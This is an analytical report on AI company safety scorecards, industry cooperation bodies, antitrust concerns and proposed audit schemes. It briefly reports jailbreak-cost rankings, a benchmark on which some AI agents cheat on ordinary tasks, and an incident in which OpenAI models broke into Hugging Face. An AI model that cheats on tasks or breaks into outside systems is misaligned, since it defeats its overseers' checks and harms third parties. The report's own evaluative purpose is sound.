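The institute's publicity is less exact than its reports. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, announced that five leading companies had taken part in the survey "for the first time", but only Anthropic and Google DeepMind were new respondents.

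### Did low grades put companies off?

A company answers the questionnaire before it knows its new grade, so if a grade deters it from answering, it must be the previous one. The four editions contain 21 cases in which a previously graded company received the questionnaire again. Companies answered in six of the seven cases where the previous grade was C- or better, but in only seven of the 14 where it was D+ or worse.

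This gap is weak evidence of deterrence. A gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in eight even if the 21 cases were independent, and they are not, because the same companies appear repeatedly. All seven of the better grades went to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The gap also comes mostly from companies that had never answered. In six of the seven cases where a company with a low grade did not answer, it had not answered the previous questionnaire either. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral all ignored their first questionnaire before they had been graded, so a published grade cannot have caused their initial silence, although they may have expected a bad one.

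A better test is whether companies that used to respond to the index stop after a low grade. In five of the six cases where a company responded and then got a D+ or worse, it responded again. Zhipu did so even after an F. The exception is xAI, which failed to submit a response in 2026 for the first time since the index began.

Four companies got a D in December 2025, with scores between 1.02 and 1.17. Afterwards, Meta answered the rater for the first time, Z.ai answered again, xAI stopped answering, and DeepSeek still did not answer. These four cases don't reveal a typical effect of a D on a company's willingness to cooperate with a rater.

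Other events could explain the two changes. By July 2026 xAI had been renamed SpaceXAI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, and a company that is reorganising might simply miss a deadline. Meta had reshuffled its leadership, and the institute's reviewers then noticed a change in its attitude to the risks of advanced AI. Neither company's motives are clear from the record, and two changes are too few to separate the effect of a grade from the effects of other events in those seven months.

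xAI's silence may not explain its fall from a D to an F. Its score fell by 0.52, but DeepSeek's fell by 0.55 although it did not answer either time, and Z.ai's fell by 0.24 although it answered both times. Reviewers also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and criticised the company over reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of minors.

### When staying away lowers the grade

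Answering the questionnaire is one of the ten information-sharing indicators. Four others each concern whether a company has voluntarily joined or endorsed a G7 reporting scheme, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the safety commitments companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, or an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The institute issued the superintelligence statement, so it is partly grading companies on whether they agree with its position.

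This creates a circularity: low-rated companies will tend to stay out of voluntary schemes partly because staying out lowers their grades.

The size of the effect depends on how much weight the experts give each indicator. If they weighted all ten information-sharing indicators equally, the questionnaire would count for a tenth of that domain, or a sixtieth of the overall score. Going from no credit to full credit on it would then raise the overall score by about 0.07 points. Refusing all five voluntary schemes would lower the score by up to 0.36 points, slightly more than the difference between a C+ and a C.

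A difference of just 0.07 points could have changed two companies' grades in July 2026. A D- starts at 0.7, so xAI, which scored 0.65, could have avoided an F by answering. A D+ starts at 1.3, so Meta, which scored 1.32, could have stayed at a D by not answering. Both scores would still have moved in the same direction, but the grade cutoffs may partly explain the most quotable contrast in the table, that Meta answered and rose a grade while xAI stopped answering and failed.

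A company's answers to the questionnaire can also affect its grades in other domains. The questions are mainly about whistleblowing, which is graded under governance, and a company that keeps its whistleblowing policy private can earn credit for it only by describing it to the institute. The first edition explicitly penalized companies that did not engage, lowering their grade by one step in the domain then called transparency and communications. Even if a step meant a whole letter, the penalty would have lowered the overall score by only about 0.17.

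Leaving out information sharing and averaging the July 2026 letter grades for the other five domains produces almost the same ranking. Only Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which were 0.01 points apart, change places. The circularity is a bigger problem for anyone who compares grades with cooperation, because the incident-reporting indicator also uses the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement as evidence. A fair comparison would have to remove every indicator that uses cooperation as evidence.

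A rater that wants companies to disclose more can still reasonably penalise silence. But grades designed to change companies' behaviour are a poor measure of how grades affect that behaviour.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A second scorecard, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, has a longer record and clearer evidence of companies withdrawing cooperation. Researchers at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) and other universities produce the index, which measures how much companies disclose about their large general-purpose models. Its 100 indicators include where the training data came from, how much energy training used and how people use the finished model. The index measures transparency rather than safety, but companies face a similar choice about whether to help their graders.

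For the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in October 2023, researchers scored ten companies using public information and gave them a chance to dispute their scores. The average score was 37 out of 100. For the second edition, in May 2024, the researchers asked companies to write their own reports, and 14 did. The average rose to 58.

Much of that increase reflected real disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators for the 2024 edition. Several disclosed for the first time how much computing power they had used to train their main models. Every company assessed in both years published something new. This is probably the best evidence that an AI scorecard has changed what companies do, although the request for a report may have mattered more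 than the earlier scores.

The average score fell to about 41 in the third edition, in December 2025. The researchers had made several indicators harder, so a lower score does not always mean that a company disclosed less. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it had the third-highest score that year.

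Participation fell more sharply than the scores. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report dropped from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The researchers contacted 23 companies and received seven reports. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the seven as IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta. All seven had also reported in 2024.

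The researchers scored six other companies from public information: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. Anthropic and Mistral had written their own reports the year before. The remaining ten of the 23 got no score, so they faced no penalty in the published table for staying silent. The Future of Life Institute grades companies whether or not they cooperate, so they can't avoid a grade that way.

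| Company | Wrote its own report in 2024 | Wrote its own report in 2025 | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | −2 |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | −5 |
| Google | Yes | Yes | −6 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | −14 |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | −29 |
| Mistral | Yes | No | −37 |

These falls came after the companies had decided whether to report, so they cannot explain which companies left. Mistral's 2024 score appears to have been in the low to mid-50s, not far below the average of 58, so a humiliating score does not seem to have driven it away. The four other companies without their own reports had never received a score from this index before.

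A company that stops cooperating with one scorecard may still cooperate with another. Anthropic stopped writing reports for Stanford's index in 2025, but that autumn it answered the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire for the first time. Meta reported to Stanford but did not answer the institute's questionnaire until 2026. Of the seven companies that both scorecards covered in December 2025, OpenAI and Google cooperated with both, DeepSeek and Alibaba with neither, and Anthropic, Meta and xAI with one. Not cooperating with one scorecard is therefore weak evidence that a company rejects outside scrutiny in general.

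Stanford's index has a similar circularity problem. Wan and colleagues find that companies that write their own reports and discuss them at length with the researchers score considerably higher. They attribute this partly to effort. A company that spends weeks finding and publishing information will earn points that an equally open company misses if it spends less time on this.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle of the index in 2025. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid very low scores but have little reason to seek very high ones. The top three, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses. Those customers may demand more information before they buy, in which case the main pressure would come from them rather than from the index. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI concludes that transparency depends mostly on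 each company's own priorities, not on incentives across the industry.

### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, rates companies on their published safety frameworks. It considers how well a company identifies risks, whether it sets measurable limits, how it reduces the risks and who is responsible for doing so. In 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, and rated none of them better than "weak".

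SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024, but this did not keep two leading companies, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, from scoring lower in a later round. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said Google did some good safety research but made few solid commitments in its policies.

The three scorecards are not fully independent, because the Future of Life Institute's has drawn on the other two. In July 2025 the institute used SaferAI's assessment for its safety frameworks domain. Its own panel has graded that domain since then, using SaferAI's indicators and, in 2026, SaferAI's evidence. The institute's first edition also included Stanford's 2024 results among its indicators. A company's low ratings on more than one scorecard may therefore partly reflect the same underlying material.

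### What companies changed

The institute tells each company how to improve its grade. In July 2025 it said its suggestions required "relatively modest effort", so they are a fair test of whether companies will take easy steps to get a better grade.

| The institute's advice | What had happened by July 2026 |
|---|---|
| July 2025: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI should publish their full whistleblowing policies | Anthropic had; Google DeepMind and Meta had shared only some details or related policies; xAI had not |
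| July 2025: xAI should strengthen its draft safety framework | xAI published a formal version by December 2025 |
| July 2025: Zhipu AI and DeepSeek should publish safety frameworks | Neither had |
| December 2025: Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud should answer the questionnaire | Only Meta had |
| December 2025: Meta should sign the European code of practice, and Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud should consider it | Meta had declined; the other three had taken no public position |

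Anthropic's whistleblowing policy is the most promising case. The institute had told Anthropic to meet OpenAI's standard, and in late 2025 the company shared details of its policy with the institute, promised to publish it and then did. This is consistent with the idea that a scorecard can prompt a company to match a rival. But OpenAI had published its own policy only after journalists reported that it contained highly restrictive clauses against criticising the company. Bad press about one practice may be more effective than a mediocre overall grade.

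Companies had reasons besides the grades to publish safety frameworks. Zhipu, Meta, xAI and others had promised in Seoul to do so, and deadlines under European law and American state laws were approaching. The institute links the fuller frameworks of 2026 to those deadlines. Zhipu had still not published a framework two years after its promise and a year after the institute's reminder, which suggests that neither promises nor grades are enough on their own to make a company publish.

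A company that follows the advice may also gain little from it. After xAI published its framework, its grade for safety frameworks stayed at D+ and its overall score fell from 1.23 to 1.17. The reviewers thought the framework covered too few risks and did not explain what would happen if a model crossed a threshold. They may well have been right, but a manager at xAI who had argued for cooperating with the institute would have had little to show for it. xAI did not respond to the next edition.

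Leading companies retreated from some safety practices and pledges despite good grades. In July 2025 the institute praised Anthropic for running the only trial of whether its model helped people with biological weapons, and for not training its models on users' conversations. By December, Anthropic had left such a trial out of its latest round of risk assessment and had begun training on users' conversations by default. Its overall score still rose slightly, from 2.64 to 2.67, because gains in other areas outweighed these losses. In 2026, the leading companies drew criticism for their weakened pause pledges but kept their top rankings.

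Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that companies initially had little or no interest in taking part, and he takes the growing number of answers as a sign that they care. The rise from two answers to five partly supports this view, but the number did not rise between the last two editions.

### What companies object to

Mistral has made the most detailed public objection. Its models are open-weight, meaning customers can download them, adjust them and run them on their own computers. The company told Axios that its customers can therefore build in whatever safety controls they need, and that it is risky to let a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone. If Mistral is right, the index's reviewers are looking for safeguards at the developer when they should be looking at its customers. The reviewers would presumably reply that a criminal can download the same model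 and remove the controls, which is why they criticised Meta for releasing its models openly in 2024.

Openness cannot explain all of Mistral's poor marks. The company also ranked near the bottom of Stanford's 2025 index, in which developers of open models scored higher on average than developers of closed ones. And Mistral lacks a safety framework and a whistleblowing policy, which a company can publish even if its models are open.

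The case that the index has treated Chinese companies unfairly is stronger, and the institute itself put forward much of it. In July 2025 the institute acknowledged that its method was "rather Western-centric", because it rewards companies for regulating themselves and publishing the details. Chinese companies already face binding rules on generative AI, so they have less reason to write voluntary policies. For the next edition, the institute gave its reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation. Zhipu's score rose from 0.62 to 1.12 and DeepSeek's from 0.37 to 1.02, which took both from an F to a D.

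The guide may not have caused the whole increase, since both companies had also taken steps of their own. Zhipu, for instance, had let outside testers publish their results uncensored. DeepSeek ignored the next questionnaire too, despite the fairer method and its better grade, so resentment at an unfair grade may not have been the reason it stayed away.

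## Which AI developers work together, and whether grades explain it

Answering a rater's questionnaire is easier than telling a competitor about a flaw in one's own model. Safety grades don't explain well which developers joined which groups, although membership of the main body through which frontier developers warn one another seems to fit the prediction that ratings would narrow cooperation. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are the only four of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index that belong to it, and they also have the best grades.

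### The Frontier Model Forum

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. According to Felstead, Amazon and Meta had joined by late 2025. The Forum still had six members in June 2026.

The Forum spent about a year working out with its members' experts and lawyers what competitors could safely tell each other. All the members then signed the agreement of March 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers three kinds of information, which members share only with each other:

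- Flaws in models, such as prompts that defeat safeguards (known as jailbreaks) or training data that someone has tampered with.
- Threats, such as who is trying to get unauthorised access to a model and how.
- Worrying abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

Information about models' abilities is probably the most commercially sensitive, because a developer that describes what its newest model can do is also describing its next product.

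In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks. They had also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for handling biology and cybersecurity questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The update gives no figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether a particular member sends many warnings or none.

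The Forum also planned to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. At the time, the institute had graded four non-members, and each had a D or a D-. The Forum may have had ungraded companies in mind, but if it wanted to keep low-rated developers out, it would have had little reason to announce such a plan.

Some members cooperate more closely than others. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that in April those three companies were using the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation", in which a competitor collects a model's answers to train its own. The three have the top grades, but they also had a commercial reason to cooperate, since they sell access to models that rivals want to copy. Distillation can be a safety problem too, because the copy may lack the original's safeguards. Still, it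 would be awkward to admit Chinese developers, whatever their grades, to an exchange that helps American companies catch Chinese copyists.

### Joint tests and a planned authority

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in a joint evaluation. They were the top two companies in that July's index. But if they agreed to the evaluation before that edition came out, OpenAI's latest grade at the time was a D+ and Google DeepMind ranked above it, so Anthropic would have passed over a better-rated partner. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed newer safety partnerships with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

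The same three companies are planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and in July 2026 proposed an American organisation, funded mostly by the industry, to test the most powerful systems before release, according to The Straits Times. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. As of September, the companies hoped to launch their version by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

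The companies had originally wanted the federal government involved. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that this plan stalled because a draft executive order lacked support within the Trump administration. 李 writes that it stalled after the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, publicly opposed it. The companies had not decided whether their own authority would test models itself or leave that to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that already does some testing. They had also not said how the authority would enforce its standards.

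Meta is the best-graded company missing from the planning group. 李 reports that the authority was not expected to evaluate Meta or many open-source developers in its first round, but might do so later if their models became capable enough. The proposed threshold therefore depends on a model's capabilities, not on how carefully its developer behaves. Because the authority would impose standards as well as offer help, being left out of the first round has both advantages and drawbacks for a company.

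Zuckerberg's opposition to a government-backed regulator also suggests that Meta may not have wanted to join. But Meta belongs to the Forum, so his opposition does not show that the company refuses to work with competitors.

### A pledge at the White House

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the end of September 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan. Signatories promise to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, meaning whether the models behave as intended. They must give the staff who oversee models enough power to stop the models from breaking into other systems. Outside assessors are to examine the companies' controls, and a board-level committee is to review internal progress reports.

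The White House announced no way to enforce the agreement. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Zuckerberg told reporters it was "a start".

xAI, which had received an F less than three months earlier, made this commitment jointly with the three best-rated companies. The White House had brought the companies together and set no minimum standard for joining. xAI's failing grade did not stop it or the others from signing. Podolny's theory of status suggests that highly rated firms would worry about being associated with a low-rated one, but they may worry less when a president has chosen the participants.

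The pledge is weak evidence that they would trust xAI with anything sensitive. Each company promised to improve its own controls, and none promised to send a warning or open a model to a rival. Nor did signing require much agreement about the danger. Two weeks earlier, Huang had called predictions that AI could destroy humanity irresponsible and unscientific, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei was calling for a slowdown. (Elon Musk, who controls xAI, supported Amodei's call, so a low grade does not always go with opposition to coordination.)

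### The alliance that the top three did not join

Nvidia and several dozen other companies launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. By 4 August the alliance had more than 120 members, including banks and software companies that use AI but do not build frontier models.

SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) describes the alliance's first proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange. Organisations would confidentially report security incidents, misbehaviour by AI agents and near misses. The alliance would analyse the reports, notify anyone affected, look for failures that recur across members and recommend fixes. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting. If the exchange works, it will resemble the nuclear industry's event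 database, but without inspectors or a regulator to support it.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the three developers with the best safety grades, had not joined the alliance, which was created to share incident reports. OpenAI and Anthropic had just had serious incidents of their own, but both had described them publicly, so staying out did not mean hiding them. Absence from a joint body is therefore a poor measure of how safe a developer is.

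The companies' business models offer a better explanation. The three missing companies make closed models, which customers can use but not download, as Uko (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance*. Three days before the alliance launched, Nvidia and 24 other companies signed a letter supporting open-weight models while the American government was considering banning Chinese ones. According to James (2026), in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, none of the signatories sold access to a closed frontier model.

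The two camps overlap. Microsoft and Amazon are members of the Frontier Model Forum and also contributed security software to the alliance. They could pass lessons from one group to the other, although the Forum's agreement restricts what they may share.

### Setting membership beside the grades

The table shows the nine companies in the July 2026 index and three of the joint efforts.

| Company | Grade and score | Home country | Frontier Model Forum | Planning the Standards Authority | White House commitment |
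|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | United States | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | United States | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | United States (parent company) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | United States | Yes | No | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | China | No | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | China | No | No | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | United States | No | No | Yes |
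| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | China | No | No | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | France | No | No | No |

The four Forum members are the four highest-graded of the nine companies. Four companies picked at random would be the top four only one time in 126.

But the grades came too late to explain the membership. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google helped found the Forum 17 months before the institute published its first index. Two other members, Microsoft and Amazon, are not in the index, so the Forum cannot have required members to have a grade from the institute.

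The match is also new. The next table shows how the Forum's present members ranked in each edition.

| Edition | Companies graded | Ranks of the Forum's present members | Companies outside the Forum that ranked above Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | 1, 2, 3 and 6 | Z.ai and xAI |
| July 2025 | 7 | 1, 2, 3 and 5 | xAI |
| December 2025 | 8 | 1, 2, 3 and 6 | xAI and Z.ai |
| July 2026 | 9 | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | None |

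Meta had a worse score than xAI in the first three editions, yet in late 2025 Meta was in the Forum and xAI was not. The match between grades and membership became perfect in July 2026 because the grades changed. The Future of Life Institute reports that Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

Cooperation might raise grades instead, since the institute gives some credit for it. The institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment partly because of the company's "diverse engagement with external testing". The direct credit for belonging to the Forum is probably small. With equal weights, an information-sharing indicator accounts for only about 0.07 points, while Meta leads Z.ai by 0.44. Members may also have become safer by using each other's warnings, as nuclear operators seem to have done. That benefit could be larger than the direct credit, but nobody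 outside the Forum has the information to measure it.

### What else could explain the pattern

Nationality mostly explains which developers work together. All five American companies in the index signed the White House commitment, and none of the four foreign ones did. Grades cannot explain that split, because two of the foreign companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, scored higher than xAI. Every American company in the index except xAI belongs to the Forum, and none of the foreign ones do. xAI has the worst grade of the five American companies, but that would happen by chance one time in five, so it is much weaker evidence that grades matter than a chance of one in 126 would be.

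Cooperation may divide along national lines because the Forum limits its exchange to risks to national security and public safety, and American companies might hesitate to tell a Chinese rival how to break their models. A grade would do little to change that, so DeepSeek would probably still find it hard to join even if it earned an A next year.

Capability is a more likely explanation for the planned authority than grades. The three companies in the planning group are also among the leading developers, so they have the most to gain from a standard that restrains the others at the frontier. A minimum grade of C would select the same three companies, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart for now. It would be easier if Meta built a model above the authority's threshold while its grade stayed at D+. The authority would then want Meta as a member if it cared about capability, but would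 keep it out if it cared about grades.

Mistral and the three Chinese companies have all released open-weight models. Open release could lower both a company's grade and its interest in the Forum, without either affecting the other. When a developer of a closed model learns of a new jailbreak, it can change its safeguards for every customer that day. If customers have already downloaded the model, the developer can fix only the next version, so the warning is less useful. It also cannot watch how people use the downloaded copies, so it has fewer warnings to send. The institute's reviewers tend to mark developers down for the same lack of control.

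xAI remains the hardest case, because it is American and builds frontier models. Its absence from the Forum might reflect a refusal by the members, a decision not to apply or bad relations with a particular rival. Its grade is an unlikely reason, at least before July 2026, since Meta belonged with a lower one. If the Forum invites xAI into its planned pilot, an F will have proved no obstacle. If it invites only better-rated companies, the grades may have started to matter.

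There is therefore little evidence in the record that ratings have narrowed cooperation or widened it. No low-rated developer is known to have improved its grade and then joined the Forum. Ratings might still affect how much members tell each other, which cannot be seen from the membership lists.

### Antitrust law as a separate deterrent

Some cooperation may be missing because the companies' lawyers advised against it. Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case can deter developers, even where they would probably win. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and private companies can all sue, so reassurance from the federal government would not stop a competitor from going to court.

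Good intentions are little defense against some legal charges. Felstead thinks that if two developers agreed on a minimum price for their safest models so they could pay for safety research, a court could condemn the agreement without considering that reason.

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that developers test their models for dangerous abilities and all pause related work when one model fails. The risk of such a coordinated pause depends on how developers arrange it. Felstead compares four versions of the scheme.

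| How developers pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| They sign a contract to pause when any member's model fails | High, because a court may see a restriction on output |
| Each signs separately with the same auditor, and pauses when the auditor reports a failure at any of them | Uncertain, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help |
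| A law requires them to pause | None |

Public ratings could help with the first version. A July 2026 Lawfare article suggests that each developer may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. A published ranking contradicts that belief for every company except the one in first place. Companies could then respond to the same public information without an agreement. But if they promised each other to pause whenever a rater lowered someone's grade, they would again be relying on a contract.

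The version with no antitrust risk needs a government willing to act. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a report commissioned by California's governor proposed in November 2026 that the state be able to order emergency shutdowns and cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI. The incoming governor said that, starting in January, he would work with the legislature on the recommendations. Such a law could bind a developer that had an F grade and had refused every voluntary scheme.

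American companies have also had less official guidance since December 2024, when the two federal agencies withdrew guidelines from 2000 that described "safety zones" for collaborations unlikely to harm competition. On 23 February 2026 the agencies asked the public what should replace the guidelines, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged them to cover AI safety and security specifically. *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations* (2026) reports that attorneys general from at least 11 states replied with their own priorities, so companies may have to satisfy them as well as the federal agencies.

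The Justice Department has been cautious in public about collaboration between AI developers. In April 2026 its acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, said he wanted a strong American AI industry but wanted to be sure companies were not breaking the rules on sharing information and collaborating. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* also reports that he would not comment on the effort by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to stop Chinese companies copying their models.

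Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests building on existing laws. One law limits the damages that companies face over joint research, but it excludes agreements to restrict output, so Congress would have to amend it to cover a pause. A 2015 law exempts exchanges of information about cybersecurity threats and might cover some of what developers tell each other, though Felstead would prefer an explicit exemption for AI. Developers could also ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance.

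Antitrust law better explains how deeply developers cooperate than which ones take part, since a developer with a C+ would have the same antitrust fears as one with an F. The law did not prevent the Forum's exchange, although working out the legal protections took time. Felstead suggests it may be one reason OpenAI and Anthropic tested only models they had already released.

Even so, the law could eventually give grades a larger role. In September 2026 the head of Cohere, a Canadian developer, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety and asked who would write the rules. A joint safety body that rejected a competitor by private vote could face the same accusation. If it relied on an independent rater's published standard, it could at least argue that its members had not decided who could join. Its lawyers might therefore prefer to admit developers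 based on their public grades, even if its engineers would rather judge each applicant themselves.

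## Proposed rating schemes and their terms for low-rated developers

A joint safety body that wanted an outside standard for admitting members could borrow from several rating schemes that appeared in 2026. Their creators mainly wanted to inform customers and governments, so the schemes contain little that would help a low-rated developer join such a body.

### Four depths of audit

In January, Brundage and colleagues published the most detailed proposal. It has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), and at each higher level the auditor sees more of the company and relies less on its unverified claims.

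| Level | What the auditor can use | Duration | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the system's inner workings, safety documents, incident records and staff interviews | Months | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud |
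| AAL-3, high | Every model, records of computing use, and any process or decision | Several years | Tampering with the monitoring, or collusion |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, the hardware itself, and inspections at short notice | Continuous | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. A company that trains frontier models can easily afford either audit, so the main drawback for a low-rated developer is what the auditor might find.

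The levels grade the audit rather than the company. An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, while an AAL-3 auditor might be very confident that another company's safeguards are poor. A customer who mistook the higher level for a better grade would choose the company with poor safeguards. This mistake would be easy to make because developers could fix faults before the auditor published, so most published audits would look favourable.

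That chance to fix faults is also the main benefit the scheme offers a weak developer. The company could correct factual errors in the draft and respond to the conclusions, and the auditor would recommend fixes. Auditors who worked for several developers could spread good safeguards among them, so a company that no rival wanted to help might still learn from its rivals. Sharing auditors could also leak trade secrets.

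Brundage and colleagues expect developers to have several reasons to seek audits. Business customers and government agencies could prefer audited developers, insurers could offer better terms to firms that build on audited models, and a developer facing a lawsuit could use the audit as evidence of reasonable care. But Brundage and colleagues doubt that markets will be enough, because some developers hardly sell to businesses and others may profit from cutting corners. They want governments to require audits when buying AI for areas such as health and defence. A developer with terrible results could satisfy a rule that specified only an audit level, so the buyer would also need to set a minimum result.

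A low-rated developer has the most to gain from a lenient auditor. Even if the fee does not depend on the findings, an auditor may fear losing future work or access. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1, an independence standard that Brundage and colleagues cite, cannot deal with the threat of losing access. The standard's employment check also misses pending job offers, so auditors could be hoping to work for the company they are examining.

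### A ranking with a minimum standard

In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI published a narrower rating. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* ranks four models by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reusable way past their safeguards against chemical, biological and cyber misuse. FAR.AI found no such method for the two top-ranked models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one for either would cost more than $14,000. Finding one cost under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5.

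These results distinguish between companies that got the same grade in the Future of Life Institute's July index. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both got a C, yet an attacker would have had to spend more than 40 times as much on OpenAI's model as on Google's. A rival would have learned little from the C about whether Google could protect a model against misuse. However, the leaderboard does not cover how a company handles secrets or incidents, which matters more to a rival about to share either.

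FAR.AI also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which lists attacks that any frontier model should withstand. It includes an attack only if other developers already run a defence against it. A company that falls short therefore cannot claim that meeting the standard is impossible, and it has working examples to copy. FAR.AI suggests that governments could make the standard a condition of public contracts. It stresses that passing does not necessarily make a model secure, and it plans to raise the standard as attacks and defences change.

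The launch announcement includes no response from Google or xAI. Google's later results do not show whether it responded, because the available figures come from a different test.

### A tracker without a pass mark

Those later figures come from Gray Swan, an AI security company whose *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks by early December 2026. On its test of safeguards against chemical weapons, attackers had a 5.7% chance of breaking Google's Gemini 4 Neon in one attempt, compared with 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. On another benchmark, which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, Neon cheated in 8% of runs and Astra in 0.8%.

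*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026), a news report of 2 December, is probably about this tracker. According to its headline, open models did worst. Gray Swan is not named in the headline or summary, but the report is tagged with the name of Zico Kolter, one of the company's founders.

The tracker's independence is debatable. Gray Swan also sells testing to frontier developers, and in *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* it promises findings rigorous enough for a customer to cite when it releases a model. An undated interview, *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter*, introduces Kolter as a member of OpenAI's board. FAR.AI also found OpenAI's safeguards stronger than Google's, which is some reassurance. But a developer could use these connections as an excuse to ignore bad results.

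### What a weak developer would give and get

| Scheme | What a low-rated developer has to do | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 audit | Pay, and open one system and some documents | Recommendations and a chance to make repairs before publication |
| FAR.AI's leaderboard and standard | Nothing to be ranked; adopt defences that others already use to pass | A target that other developers have already reached |
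| Gray Swan's tracker | Nothing | Separate results for each hazard |
| Future of Life Institute's index | Nothing, although silence costs points | Advice, and credit for disclosure |

None of these schemes lends engineers to a weak developer, as nuclear operators do for each other, or gives it access to rivals' warnings. A joint safety body would have to add that help, and several choices about the rating would affect whether a weak developer received it.

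### Ranks and thresholds

A ranking gives every developer a reason to improve, even the one in second place, but one developer always comes last. If all four models on FAR.AI's list became ten times harder to break, Grok would still rank last, and a joint body that admitted only the top three developers would still exclude xAI. A fixed threshold would admit all four if they met it. A threshold also suits the problem better because attackers refused by one model can try another, so safety depends on the weakest model.

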